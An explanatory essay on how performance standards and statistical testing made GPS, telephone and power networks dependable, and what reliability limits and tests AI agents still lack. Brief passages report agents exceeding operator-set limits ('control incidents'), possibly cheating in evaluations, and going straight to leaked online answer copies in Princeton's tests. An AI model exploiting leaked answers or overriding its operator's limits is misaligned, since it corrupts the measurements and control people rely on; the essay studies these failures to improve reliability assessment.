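# How standards made GPS, telephones and electricity safe to ignore, and what AI agents still lack

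## What it means for a technology to be safely ignorable

Most people don't check whether the Global Positioning System (GPS), the telephone network or the electricity supply is working before they follow a map, make a call or plug in a lamp. All three fail from time to time, but their users mostly disregard the possibility. Many people would like to treat AI agents the same way. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools over several steps, with little or no human approval along the way. Its appeal is that the user can hand over an errand and stop thinking about it.

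A technology is safely ignorable when its users would lose more by checking it than by not checking it. Checking means comparing the technology's output with something independent before relying on it, for example by glancing at a street sign or reading an agent's order before it goes out.

People also ignore technologies without ever having made that comparison, sometimes because they do not know they are using them. Satellite navigation is a clear case. The American GPS is one of several global navigation satellite systems (GNSS); Russia, China and the European Union run others. In *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS*, a study by the consultancy London Economics for the UK Space Agency, Flytkjær and Sabri (2023) write that many critical sectors depend on these signals, in many cases "without their explicit knowledge". They give no figure for this, so it is more an expert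 judgement than a measurement. A British government review had similarly warned in 2018 that awareness of GNSS was "out of step with our actual dependence upon it", as quoted on the government's guidance page *Positioning, Navigation and Timing* (2025).

The study estimates that a seven-day loss of all satellite navigation would cost the UK £7.6 billion. Stock exchanges and bank trading floors, which use the satellites as a clock, would lose nothing because they own precise oscillators that keep time without the signal. Ports would lose £1.3 billion because their automatic cranes would stop and they have no substitute. Trading floors can therefore safely ignore the satellites, while ports that ignore them are relying on long outages being rare. Europe's Galileo system had a long outage in July 2019, when it lost every service except search and rescue for about a week.

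*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines trust as accepted dependence, and notes that the acceptance may be written into a contract or may be unthinking. It defines dependability as the ability to deliver a service that people can *justifiably* trust. The port and the trading floor both trust the satellites, but only the trading floor has a justification that would hold through a week's outage.

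### When a check is worth making

Let p be the chance that a technology fails on a given use, and L the loss if the failure goes unnoticed. Let c be the cost of a check, and d the share of failures that the check catches and the user would otherwise have missed. On average the check saves p × d × L, so it is worth making when

p × d × L > c.

Factories have used a version of this for decades. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming compared the fraction of defective parts in a delivery with the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the finished product later, which is the same inequality with d = 1. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a consultancy newsletter, works through two of Deming's examples. In the first, a television maker buys circuits of which 0.015 percent are defective. Testing a circuit costs $0.30, and repairing a set with a bad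 one costs $30. The expected saving from a test is 0.00015 × $30, or less than half a cent, so the maker should test none of them. It was testing them all, which wasted nearly $18 on every 60-circuit television. In the second, a department store gets 0.1 percent of its transactions wrong. A check costs $0.25 and correcting a missed mistake costs $500, so the expected saving from a check is $0.50 and the store should check every transaction, even though 99.9 percent are correct.

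Deming's rule applies only if the failure rate is stable and somebody keeps measuring it. Papadakis, a manufacturing quality supervisor who tested the rule on real production lines in the 1980s, calls continuous monitoring a critical assumption. In several of his cases the process never became good enough, and the factory had to keep inspecting every piece. A householder who never tests the mains is in the same position as the television maker, but only because other people monitor the failure rate for them.

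A technology can become safe to ignore in several ways. Suppose a service fails once in 100 uses, each failure loses $100, and a $0.50 check catches 80 percent of failures. The check saves an average of $0.80 per use (0.01 × 0.8 × $100), so it is worth making. If any one of those three factors is divided by ten, the saving drops to $0.08 and the check is no longer worth its cost. Failures could become rarer, at 1 in 1,000 uses, or less costly, at $10 each. They could also become so obvious that the check catches only 8 percent of them that the user would otherwise have missed. Finally, a supplier could refund $90 of each $100 loss, which reduces the user's own loss to $10, so the user can stop checking. This makes the service safe to ignore only for the user, because the other $90 is still lost and a check still saves the user and the supplier together $0.80 per use.

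The inequality determines whether to check a technology, but not whether to use it. If the only available check catches almost no failures, d is close to zero and checking is never worthwhile, however dangerous the technology is. The user then needs a backup or a different technology. A user can apply the same inequality to a backup, with c as its cost and d as the share of failures it covers.

American negligence law has a similar formula. *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case, concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand wrote that liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the injury, P, times its size, L: B < PL. He added that the danger varies with place and time, since a barge is more likely to break away in a storm and does more damage in a crowded harbor. The p and L in the checking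 inequality also vary, so a technology can be safely ignorable for one job and not for another. Hand's L includes harm to strangers, which a user may well leave out when deciding whether to check.

### How the three older systems work

GPS consists of at least 24 satellites, which the US Space Force operates about 20,200 kilometres above the Earth. Each one carries atomic clocks and constantly broadcasts the time and its own position. *How Do You Measure Your Location Using GPS?*, from the US government's measurement institute, NIST, explains that a phone calculates its distance from a satellite by comparing the time a signal left with the time it arrived and multiplying the difference by the speed of light. Three distances would fix the phone's position if its own clock were perfect. But phones have cheap clocks, and light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so even a tiny timing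 error would make the position badly wrong. Because the same clock error distorts every distance by the same amount, the receiver can treat it as a fourth unknown, alongside its three coordinates, and use a fourth satellite to solve for it. This gives the receiver accurate time as well as a position, which is why exchanges and phone networks can use GPS as a clock.

On a traditional telephone line, lifting the handset closes an electrical circuit to the local exchange. The exchange detects the current and sends back a dial tone to signal that it is ready for a number. The phone transmits the digits as pulses or as pairs of tones. The leading digits identify the destination exchange, and the last few identify a line there. The local exchange looks up a route and reserves a free channel on it, trying another route if the first is full. The destination exchange rings the phone if the line is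 free and otherwise returns a busy signal. When someone answers, the exchanges connect the two lines and hold the path open until one side hangs up. Newer networks send speech as packets of data and don't need to hold a path open, but they still have to translate the number into a destination and find a route to it.

Electricity leaves the power station at high voltage because the same power then needs less current, so less energy is lost as heat in the wires. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides the journey into long-distance transmission, substations that change the voltage and hold switching and protection equipment, and local distribution. In the United States, a final transformer lowers the supply to 120 volts, according to Lehigh University's *Transporting Electricity*. Inside the building, the current passes through a panel of fuses or circuit breakers, which cut off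 a circuit when it draws more current than its wires can safely carry. Many circuits also have a ground-fault device, which compares the current going out with the current coming back and cuts the power if some is missing, because it may be flowing through a person. The socket also has a connection to earth, so that a fault in a metal appliance sends current into the ground and trips the protection before anyone touches the casing.

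### What an AI agent does

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments. It distinguishes them from chatbots, which interact only with the user, and from conventional software, which cannot carry out incomplete instructions. Its example is Operator, an OpenAI product that could compare and buy goods through a web browser.

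Suppose a user asks an agent for a new fridge water filter that costs under $40 and arrives by Friday. The agent's software passes the request to the model, along with a list of available tools: a browser, the user's email and a stored payment card. The model outputs a command, such as a search of the email for the fridge's model number. The software runs the search and returns the result to the model, which outputs the next command, to look for matching filters in an online shop. This loop repeats to compare prices, check the delivery date and pay. It ends when the model outputs a message telling the user that the filter is on its way. Nobody approved the steps in between. If the email search found the invoice for the family's previous fridge, the filter will not fit, but the user will receive the same message as if everything had gone right.

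### Absent, wrong, and wrong without warning

A service can fail by being unavailable or by giving wrong results, and engineers measure the two separately. Availability is the share of time a service works. Telephone companies cared about it above all, and Avižienis and colleagues trace one international definition of dependability, which centres on availability, to the telephone industry's standards organization.

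In satellite navigation, integrity is the assurance that a system will not give a badly wrong answer without a timely warning. The US government's *2020 SPS performance standard*, which sets out what civilian GPS signals must deliver, defines a major service failure as an error in a satellite's signal that exceeds a set tolerance without a timely alert. High availability is not evidence of integrity. A receiver that always displayed a position a kilometre off, with no warning, would have perfect availability but very poor integrity. A provider can also reduce availability to improve integrity, by shutting off any signal it doubts.

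A silent failure is a wrong result that looks right and comes with no warning. Avižienis and colleagues call this an "unsignaled" failure and use "silent" for a system that delivers nothing at all. The two main attacks on GPS are jamming and spoofing. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with radio noise, and the user can see that the receiver has lost its position. Spoofing broadcasts counterfeit signals, so the receiver shows a false position without warning. Flytkjær and Sabri cite a 2013 University of Texas experiment that led a superyacht well off course without the crew noticing or the navigation equipment detecting it. Spoofing has since become routine near war zones. Weeden, a space-policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, cites a 2024 report by the flight-operations group OpsGroup that found more than 1,500 flights a day affected.

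Visible failures can still be expensive. Flytkjær and Sabri estimate that a day of jamming around the Port of Dover, where everyone would know something was wrong, could cost up to £334 million, the value of all the goods that pass through in a day. But when failures are visible, people can react to them and don't have to keep checking for trouble when there is none.

The older systems have some silent failures too. A dead socket is obvious, but a socket with a broken earth connection runs a lamp perfectly well until the lamp develops a fault. A caller who reaches the wrong person usually finds out within a few words. The agent that ordered the wrong filter did not find out so quickly. When a technology's failures are mostly silent, it is safe to ignore only if they are rare or do little harm, or if someone else covers the loss.

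### Who supplies the numbers

A user who does not check has to rely on other people's knowledge of p and L, or on their money to cover a loss. Standards bodies write performance standards, which state in numbers how well a system must work, and interface standards, which state how products connect and exchange signals so that different makers' products work together. GPS has one of each, and Weeden gives them much of the credit for its worldwide adoption. Certifiers are independent bodies that examine a product, company or person and confirm that it meets a standard. Regulators are public authorities that can make rules binding and punish those who break them; many standards are voluntary until a regulator or legislature adopts them. Insurers take on part of a loss in return for a premium, so they have a reason to estimate p and L carefully. After harm occurs, courts decide who must pay for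 it and whether somebody should have taken more care.

One faulty lamp can involve all of them. A standards body wrote the requirements for its insulation, a certifier tested a sample, and a regulator can order the maker to recall the rest. An insurer pays for the burnt kitchen, and a court decides whether the maker must reimburse the insurer. Sometimes one organization fills several of these roles. The US government owns and operates GPS and wrote its performance standard, which also serves as a basis for certifying aircraft receivers. Its Federal Aviation Administration publishes quarterly reports on how well the signals perform. For AI agents, Chan and colleagues still listed certification and insurance in 2025 as potential ways to give companies the assurance they might want before handing over valuable work.

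## Setting a numerical limit on failure

A performance standard sets an upper limit on p, the chance of failure in the checking inequality. Users can rely on that limit as long as the provider meets the standard. Most of the work of writing such a standard is defining what counts as a failure.

### One clause of the GPS standard

The Department of Defense's performance standard for civilian GPS signals, revised in 2020, limits ranging errors, which a satellite's own signal adds when a receiver measures its distance from that satellite. In any hour, there may be at most a 1 in 100,000 chance that this error exceeds 4.42 times the accuracy figure the satellite is broadcasting and no alert follows within 10 seconds. The clause specifies a service, a failure, conditions, a time window, a probability and a warning.

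The service is the signal from one satellite, not the position on a phone's screen. A failure is an error beyond a tolerance, which is 4.42 times the figure the satellite broadcasts for the current accuracy of its signal. If that figure is 2.4 metres, the tolerance is about 10.6 metres. Inside GNSS, a trade magazine, explains the multiplier. If errors follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is the broadcast figure, 1 in 100,000 will be more than 4.42 standard deviations from zero. The clause therefore amounts to a commitment that large errors are no more common than the broadcast figure implies.

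The clause applies only if a receiver can track the satellite, the satellite's broadcast status is healthy, and the error was within tolerance when the hour began. It excludes errors in correcting for the delay that the upper atmosphere adds to the signal, and any error in the receiver itself. A driver whose map shows the wrong street may therefore not have experienced a failure as the standard defines it. To meet the standard's definition of a warning, most kinds of alert must reach the receiver's antenna within 8 seconds. The standard assumes that the receiver takes another 2 seconds to respond.

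The Department of Defense also works out what the limit means over a year. Thirty-two satellites transmitting continuously accumulate about 280,000 hours a year, so a chance of 1 in 100,000 per hour allows about three failures a year across the whole system. An alert can be up to six hours late, so a user who relied on the faulty satellite throughout all three failures could be exposed for up to 18 hours, or 0.2 percent of the year. The average user would be exposed for about one hour, because a typical failure lasts about an hour and each satellite is visible from only a third of the Earth.

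A separate limit, on continuity, covers signals that disappear. If one of the 24 orbital slots has a working signal at the start of an hour, the chance that it lasts the hour without an unscheduled interruption must be at least 0.9998, averaged over all slots and over a year. Inside GNSS converts this to one interruption per slot every 5,000 hours, or about seven months. Interruptions that the operators announce 48 hours ahead don't count. The standard allows a signal to disappear unexpectedly 20 times as often as it allows one to be badly wrong without warning.

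The strictest limit covers common-cause failures, in which one fault affects several satellites at once. Such a fault may put two or more satellites outside the tolerance without a timely alert for at most one hundred-millionth of the time. The limit is this low because aircraft receivers detect a bad satellite by comparing it with the others, and the comparison can fail if several are wrong together. If alerts take an hour on average, this allows one such failure about every 11,400 years. Inside GNSS points out that the history of GPS is far too short to verify that, even with no known case since 1995. The limit is a commitment by the provider, and users have to decide how far to trust it.

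The Department of Defense sets these limits between the system's original design values and the best performance it can achieve, with some margin for the operators. None of the limits is calculated from the harm that an inaccurate position causes. According to Inside GNSS, they are based on more than 25 years of observed performance, which has generally been much better than the limits. The standard doesn't put a monetary value on accuracy, but it describes operations as balancing performance against "operational tempo". Uploading new data to each satellite three times a day instead of once cuts the data's maximum age from 26 hours to 10, which reduces errors but makes more work for the ground crew.

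### Three minutes a year, or six hours

AT&T's Bell System ran most of the American telephone network until 1984. For decades, AT&T expected each switch, the machine in an exchange that connects calls, to be out of action for no more than two hours in 40 years (Kuhn, 1997). That limit averages three minutes a year, or an availability of about 99.9994 percent.

The Bell System set a separate limit on wrong results. Its design objectives allowed electronic switches to mishandle at most 1 call in 10,000, according to *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors* (Toy, 1978). The engineers also divided the permitted downtime among the parts of the switch. They gave the central processor two-thirds of it, which would be two minutes of a three-minute yearly allowance, and all the other equipment shared the rest.

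As with GPS, past performance shaped the target. Toy writes that the new electronic switches had to match the reliability of the electromechanical ones they replaced. He adds that Bell could afford this because the processor made up only a small part of a large exchange's total cost. The processor's designers therefore treated cost as secondary and duplicated every essential unit.

Local telephone networks had a much looser target. Bellcore, the research company that the regional telephone companies shared after the Bell System broke up, set an availability objective of 99.93 percent for local exchange networks. That allows about 368 minutes of downtime a year, more than 120 times the allowance for a switch. The network target also covers parts such as the wire to each house, and duplicating that wire would protect only one household, not the thousands of customers that a duplicate switch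 protects.

Kuhn treats the looser figure as an economic choice. In the outages he studied from 1992 to 1994, 44 percent of the downtime came from overloads, when existing calls continue but new callers can't get through. Bigger networks could probably have prevented most of this but would have cost more, and he concludes that over decades the industry had settled on a balance between cost and reliability that its customers would accept. Customers never chose that balance directly, and until the 1980s most of them couldn't switch to another telephone company.

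### Three yardsticks for electricity

A household can lose power because the power stations cannot meet demand or because a local line breaks. Electricity can also injure someone or start a fire while the supply is working perfectly. Engineers measure these failures in different ways, and a system that does well on one measure may still do badly on the others.

Planners in much of North America build enough generating capacity that they expect a shortfall on no more than one day in ten years. Utility engineers developed this criterion in the mid-twentieth century, and regional grid bodies and regulators later adopted it. It is usually read as 0.1 days with a shortfall per year, which counts a ten-minute shortfall the same as a ten-hour one. It can also be read as 24 hours of shortfall in ten years, an average of 144 minutes a year. Neither reading measures how many people lose power.

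Great Britain has a limit of three hours of expected shortfall a year, and the government explained in 2013 how it had arrived at this. It estimated that keeping an extra megawatt of capacity available costs about £47,000 a year, and that customers lose about £17,000 for every megawatt-hour they go without. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 2.8 hours, so the extra megawatt is worth buying only if shortfalls would otherwise total more than that each year. Deming's rule for inspecting parts uses the same reasoning, with the cost of inspection in place of the cost of capacity.

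Most interruptions start in the local network, when a tree falls on a line or a digger cuts a cable. Utilities track them with two averages defined in a standard from IEEE, an international engineering society. The System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI) is the total minutes of interruption across all customers, divided by the number of customers. The System Average Interruption Frequency Index (SAIFI) is the number of customer interruptions divided by the number of customers. Suppose a utility has 10,000 customers, and in one year 1,000 of them lose power for 90 minutes and another 500 lose it for 60 minutes. Its SAIDI is 12 minutes and its SAIFI is 0.15. Both averages can be low even if a village at the end of a long rural line loses power every month.

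The IEEE standard defines the measurement but sets no limit. In the United States, state regulators decide whether to set targets for a utility and whether to penalize it for missing them. They have to weigh fewer interruptions against the cost of burying cables and trimming trees, which customers pay for through their bills. As with GPS, the reported figures depend on the definitions. American utilities usually leave out interruptions of five minutes or less and often report a second set of figures that excludes days with exceptional storms.

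For shock and fire, the rules mostly limit physical quantities instead of the number of accidents. An American ground-fault device for protecting people must trip when 6 milliamperes are missing from the returning current, and must not trip below 4. The upper limit is meant to ensure that the device cuts the power while a person can still let go of a live object. The lower limit prevents needless trips, which might tempt people to remove the device. The safety organization UL writes the standard for the device, and the National Fire Protection Association writes the wiring code that specifies where to install it. States and cities make the code law. Applying this kind of limit doesn't require estimating the chance of an electrocution. A cap on an AI agent's spending works the same way.

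### Writing the clause for an agent

The agent that ordered a water filter in the previous section is a good test case. The table fills in the six parts for an imaginary agent that only orders household supplies.

| Part | GPS clause | Household-supplies agent |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Signal from one satellite | Orders under $100 from three named shops |
| Failure | Ranging error above 4.42 times the broadcast accuracy figure | Item does not match the written request, or costs more than the stated limit |
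| Conditions | Satellite healthy, error within tolerance at the start of the hour | One fixed version of the model and its software, accurate product pages |
| Time window | Any hour | One order |
| Probability | At most 1 in 100,000 | At most 1 in 80 |
| Warning | Within 10 seconds | Before the shop's return period ends |

The figure of 1 in 80 comes from the checking inequality. If a wrong order costs the user $40, and reading each order first takes 50 cents' worth of time and catches every mistake, checking is no longer worthwhile when fewer than 1 order in 80 is wrong. For an errand like this, an agent can be less reliable than a GPS satellite and still be safe to ignore.

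The first difficulty in setting a failure limit for AI agents is defining the service it covers. People want to hand agents almost any task, but an agent that orders filters reliably may be poor at booking flights. A standards body could set a limit for an average mix of tasks, but it would mean little to a user with a different mix. It could instead set separate limits for individual tasks, but most of what people ask agents to do would then have no limit.

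Failure is harder to define for an agent than for a satellite, because surveyors can establish a GPS receiver's true position. CHAI, a coalition of health-care organizations, includes *goal completion rate* as a measure in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for medical AI. A task succeeds if the outcome matches an objective fixed in advance or a result defined by experts, and the agent did nothing unsafe or unauthorized along the way. This works when somebody can write down the right answer beforehand. If the task is "find me a good hotel near the conference", two people might see the hotel and still reasonably disagree about whether the agent succeeded.

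Test designers often mark a wrong answer as correct, even on carefully prepared tasks. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), sent to NIST, reports that incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions in agent benchmarks distorted measurements of reliability. If 1 in 100 answers in a test's answer key is wrong, the test can't show whether an agent meets a limit of 1 failure in 100,000.

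Agents' errors also vary widely in severity. A GPS ranging error is measured in metres, so one tolerance can separate acceptable errors from unacceptable ones. The Princeton University researchers contrast an agent that returns a result in the wrong format with one that deletes a company's database. Suppose an agent makes a $10 mistake once in 100 tasks and a $50,000 mistake once in 10,000. The small mistakes cost an average of 10 cents per task and the large ones $5, yet the large ones barely affect the overall failure rate. A useful standard would need a separate limit on the rate of errors at each level of harm.

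Engineers already set numerical limits on failure for industrial control equipment. The international standard IEC 61508, which the Princeton University researchers recommend as a model, defines four safety levels. For equipment in continuous use, the lowest level allows fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the highest fewer than 1 in 100 million hours. Equipment that could cause a worse accident has to meet a higher level. To apply this approach to agents, somebody would first have to list their dangerous failures, which is harder for software that can send email and run code than for a valve.

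The remaining parts are easier to write down than to keep valid. The conditions can specify a version of the model, but providers update their models often, and each update can change how reliably an agent works. Small differences in wording can also change what it does. A time window of one task makes sense only if tasks are similar in length. If each step had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the result, a 10-step task would fail about 1 percent of the time and a 300-step task about 26 percent.

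A warning requires something to detect the error, and according to the Princeton University researchers, most agents cannot tell which tasks they will get wrong. But the warning can come from another source, and it doesn't always have to come within seconds. An email from the shop a day later would be soon enough for the water filter, because the user could still return it, but any warning that comes after a database with no backup has been deleted is too late.

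That leaves the probability, which GPS's operators and the Bell System could base on long experience of one well-defined service. Agents have no comparable record, so any figure has to be based on the harm a failure would do or on someone's judgement. The Princeton University researchers suggest that agents working on their own in critical infrastructure will probably need to succeed between 99.9 and 99.999 percent of the time, and they wrote in March 2026 that no agent came close. That range is expert opinion and applies to uses where a failure could be catastrophic. They also advise companies to set thresholds by use, with a stricter one for a chatbot that handles payments than for an internal research assistant.

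### What the agent standards contain

No published standard for AI agents appears to state a maximum failure rate as of December 2026. The US government's main programme in this area is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns that adoption could suffer if people lack confidence in the reliability of agents. The programme's priorities, however, are industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) says the programme's guidelines will be voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) observes that NIST's frameworks often become part of purchasing requirements and the expectations of financial supervisors.

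The initiative began by asking for comments on agent security and on how agents should prove their identity and permissions. It also planned meetings about obstacles to adoption in finance, health care and education. NIST's later publications on agents have mostly covered similar topics. The October article *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second in a NIST series on identity and authorization. A November draft report (NIST, 2026) classifies attacks on agents and the defences against them. Identity checks and defences against attack may well prevent some failures, but a user can't learn from them how many failures to expect.

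In October NIST also joined two security agencies, NSA and CISA, in publishing ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction from anybody, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. This is a usable definition of one serious kind of failure. The practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents, but they don't limit how often the incidents may happen.

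The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation, comes closer to the question. It has a working group on accuracy and reliability, chaired by someone from the network company Cisco. AAIF's *Working Groups* assigns the group to define reliability, accuracy and consistency for agents. The group's remit also includes service-level agreements, contracts in which a supplier commits to a measurable level of service. Such an agreement could contain the kind of clause that GPS has. But the group was still working on definitions in the autumn. AAIF's *Accuracy & Reliability of AI Agents*, the programme for an online summit on 15 October, listed among its questions "What does 'reliable' actually mean for an AI agent?"

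Other bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telephone standards, are working on how to test agents. ITU's *Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents* (2025), a recommendation in force since March 2025, offers a framework to help companies understand agents and build products with them. ITU's *Assessment criteria for artificial intelligence agents* (2026) is a draft on benchmarks, and ITU (2026) registered a further project in May to make results comparable. IEEE is also developing a *Standard for Benchmarking and Performance Metrics of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents*, which favours binary, pass-or-fail measures wherever possible. Binary results are easy to count and compare, but a badly formatted answer and a deleted database count equally as failures unless the designers grade failures separately.

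It may be too early for a general limit for AI agents. The first GPS performance standard dates from 1993, when the satellites were already in service, and Inside GNSS advises the operators of other satellite systems to publish theirs once they have enough operating history. A number chosen before then could be too loose to be useful or impossible to meet. But this reason for waiting is weaker for narrow jobs such as ordering supplies, where a company could write all six parts of the clause today and collect the operating history as the agent works.

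## Testing whether an AI agent fails rarely enough

A company that sets a failure limit for its agent still has to check whether the agent meets it. It can do this directly by running the agent on many tasks and counting the failures. A stricter limit takes more runs to check.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent completes n runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, and the runs were independent of each other, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence looks for the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

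e^(−np) = 0.05, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

An agent with a failure rate above 3/n would get through n tests without a failure less than one time in 20, so a tester who sees no failures in n tests can treat 3/n as an upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The household-supplies agent in the previous section had to get fewer than 1 order in 80 wrong. Showing that takes about 240 orders without a mistake, which a small company could manage. A limit of 1 in 100,000, the figure in the GPS standard, takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the tester needs about 470,000 runs in total to support the same claim. The agent also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. An agent right at the limit has only a 5 percent chance of completing 300,000 runs without a failure, compared with 74 percent for one that fails 1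 time in a million.

The hardest part of a 300,000-run test is finding that many realistic tasks and a dependable way to mark the results. Running 26 tasks 11,500 times each would show only how the agent handles those 26. Computing time is a smaller problem. If a run takes five minutes, one copy of the agent would need almost three years to finish, but a thousand copies working in parallel would take about 25 hours.

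Existing tests are far smaller. The evaluation nonprofit METR describes about 1,000 runs for each model in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements. The runs should take about a day but usually take a week or two, because equipment and tasks break and people have to review any run in which the agent may have cheated. Even if all 1,000 runs were independent and the agent passed every one, the tester could claim only that it fails less than 0.3 percent of the time.

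### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA asked whether any shortcut could avoid this. They found that extrapolating from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs still needs far too much testing. Another possible shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs, and fail independently, both will fail together only once in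 a million runs. But Butler and Finelli found that no practical experiment could show that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

The same problem arises when one AI agent checks another's work. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites recent experiments in which agents running on the same model strongly tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates greatly underestimates how often they all fail at once.

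Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by calculating how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. For someone who starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate, the chance that software which has run for T hours without failing will run for another t hours is T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about 0.1 percent. Anyone who concludes from a short test that software is extremely reliable must therefore have largely believed it already. Other evidence, such as careful development or a good record with similar products, can justify some of that belief, but Littlewood and Strigini judged that it could not justify enough for the strictest aviation targets.

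Both papers address how much reliability anyone can demonstrate, and neither shows that such software is unreliable. Their targets are also much stricter than most proposed for agents. Princeton researchers suggest a range of 99.9 to 99.999 percent for high-stakes work without supervision. Demonstrating that would take between 3,000 and 300,000 runs without a failure, which is expensive but possible. For agents, the assumptions used to calculate the number of runs are a bigger problem than the number itself.

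### When a clean record stops counting

Engineers usually define reliability as the chance that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this definition doesn't yet transfer to AI agents. Failure is hard to define. Agents can also encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed mix of tasks to sample from.

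A clean test record can be misleading if the sample doesn't represent real use. Suppose the household-supplies agent gets 1,000 domestic orders right in testing. Using the rule of three, the tester would put its failure rate below 0.3 percent. But if 2 percent of real orders go to addresses abroad, and the agent gets half of those wrong, its real failure rate is 1 percent. Testing more domestic orders would make the tester more confident in the wrong figure.

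The count also applies only to the system that produced it. Pan and colleagues write that evidence may expire whenever the prompt, model, tools or workflow changes, and that companies should then retest whatever the change affects. A model provider could release a replacement during the two months a company spends collecting 300,000 clean runs. The old runs are some reason to expect the new version to do well, but they don't support the 95 percent bound for that version. Conditions can also change while the agent stays the same, for example when a shop redesigns its checkout page.

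Tests can also be easier than real work because the agent can find the answers. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that Rabanser and colleagues maintain, describes three leaks in their own tests. The answers were in a file that the agent could open, the names of some folders revealed which test it was taking, and copies of the answers were online. In many cases the agent went straight to an online copy. The researchers closed all three leaks before publishing their final results.

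### The Princeton study

Most tests of agents report only the share of tasks completed in a single attempt. To measure how agents fail in more detail, Rabanser and colleagues reviewed practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing. They found four recurring concerns: whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether its failures are predictable, and how much harm those failures do. They turned these concerns into twelve metrics.

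| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether repeated runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether repeated runs take their actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost, time and computing vary between runs |
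| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy on paraphrased instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often the agent is more confident in a success than in a failure |
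| Predictability | Brier score | How close stated confidence comes to the actual result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they happen |

All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. The researchers report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent could still have a high average.

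Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers and can issue refunds, change bookings and cancel flights. They used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

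Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero where possible. They also ran the tasks with five paraphrases of each instruction, with a 20 percent chance of injected faults such as failed logins and tool errors, and with altered data formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and another AI model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

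### What repeated runs add

An agent that succeeds at a task 90 percent of the time has a 99.999 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 59 percent chance of succeeding in all five (0.9^5). The first figure matters to a programmer who can try again until the code works, and the second to an airline that needs to make the same refund decision for every customer with the same claim.

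If p̂ is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p̂ − 1)^2. The score is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if the runs split evenly. An agent that approves a valid refund in three of five runs scores 0.04. One that succeeds 90 percent of the time scores 0.64.

Two agents with the same success rate can get different scores. Suppose both succeed in 90 percent of runs. One always fails the same tenth of the tasks, so it scores 1, and its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. The other scores 0.64 because it fails a tenth of the time on every task, which means its owner can't predict which runs will fail.

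An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so a high consistency score doesn't prove that an agent is good. The least accurate agent on the tracker's leaderboard completes 16.7 percent of its tasks but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than 10 of the other 14 agents.

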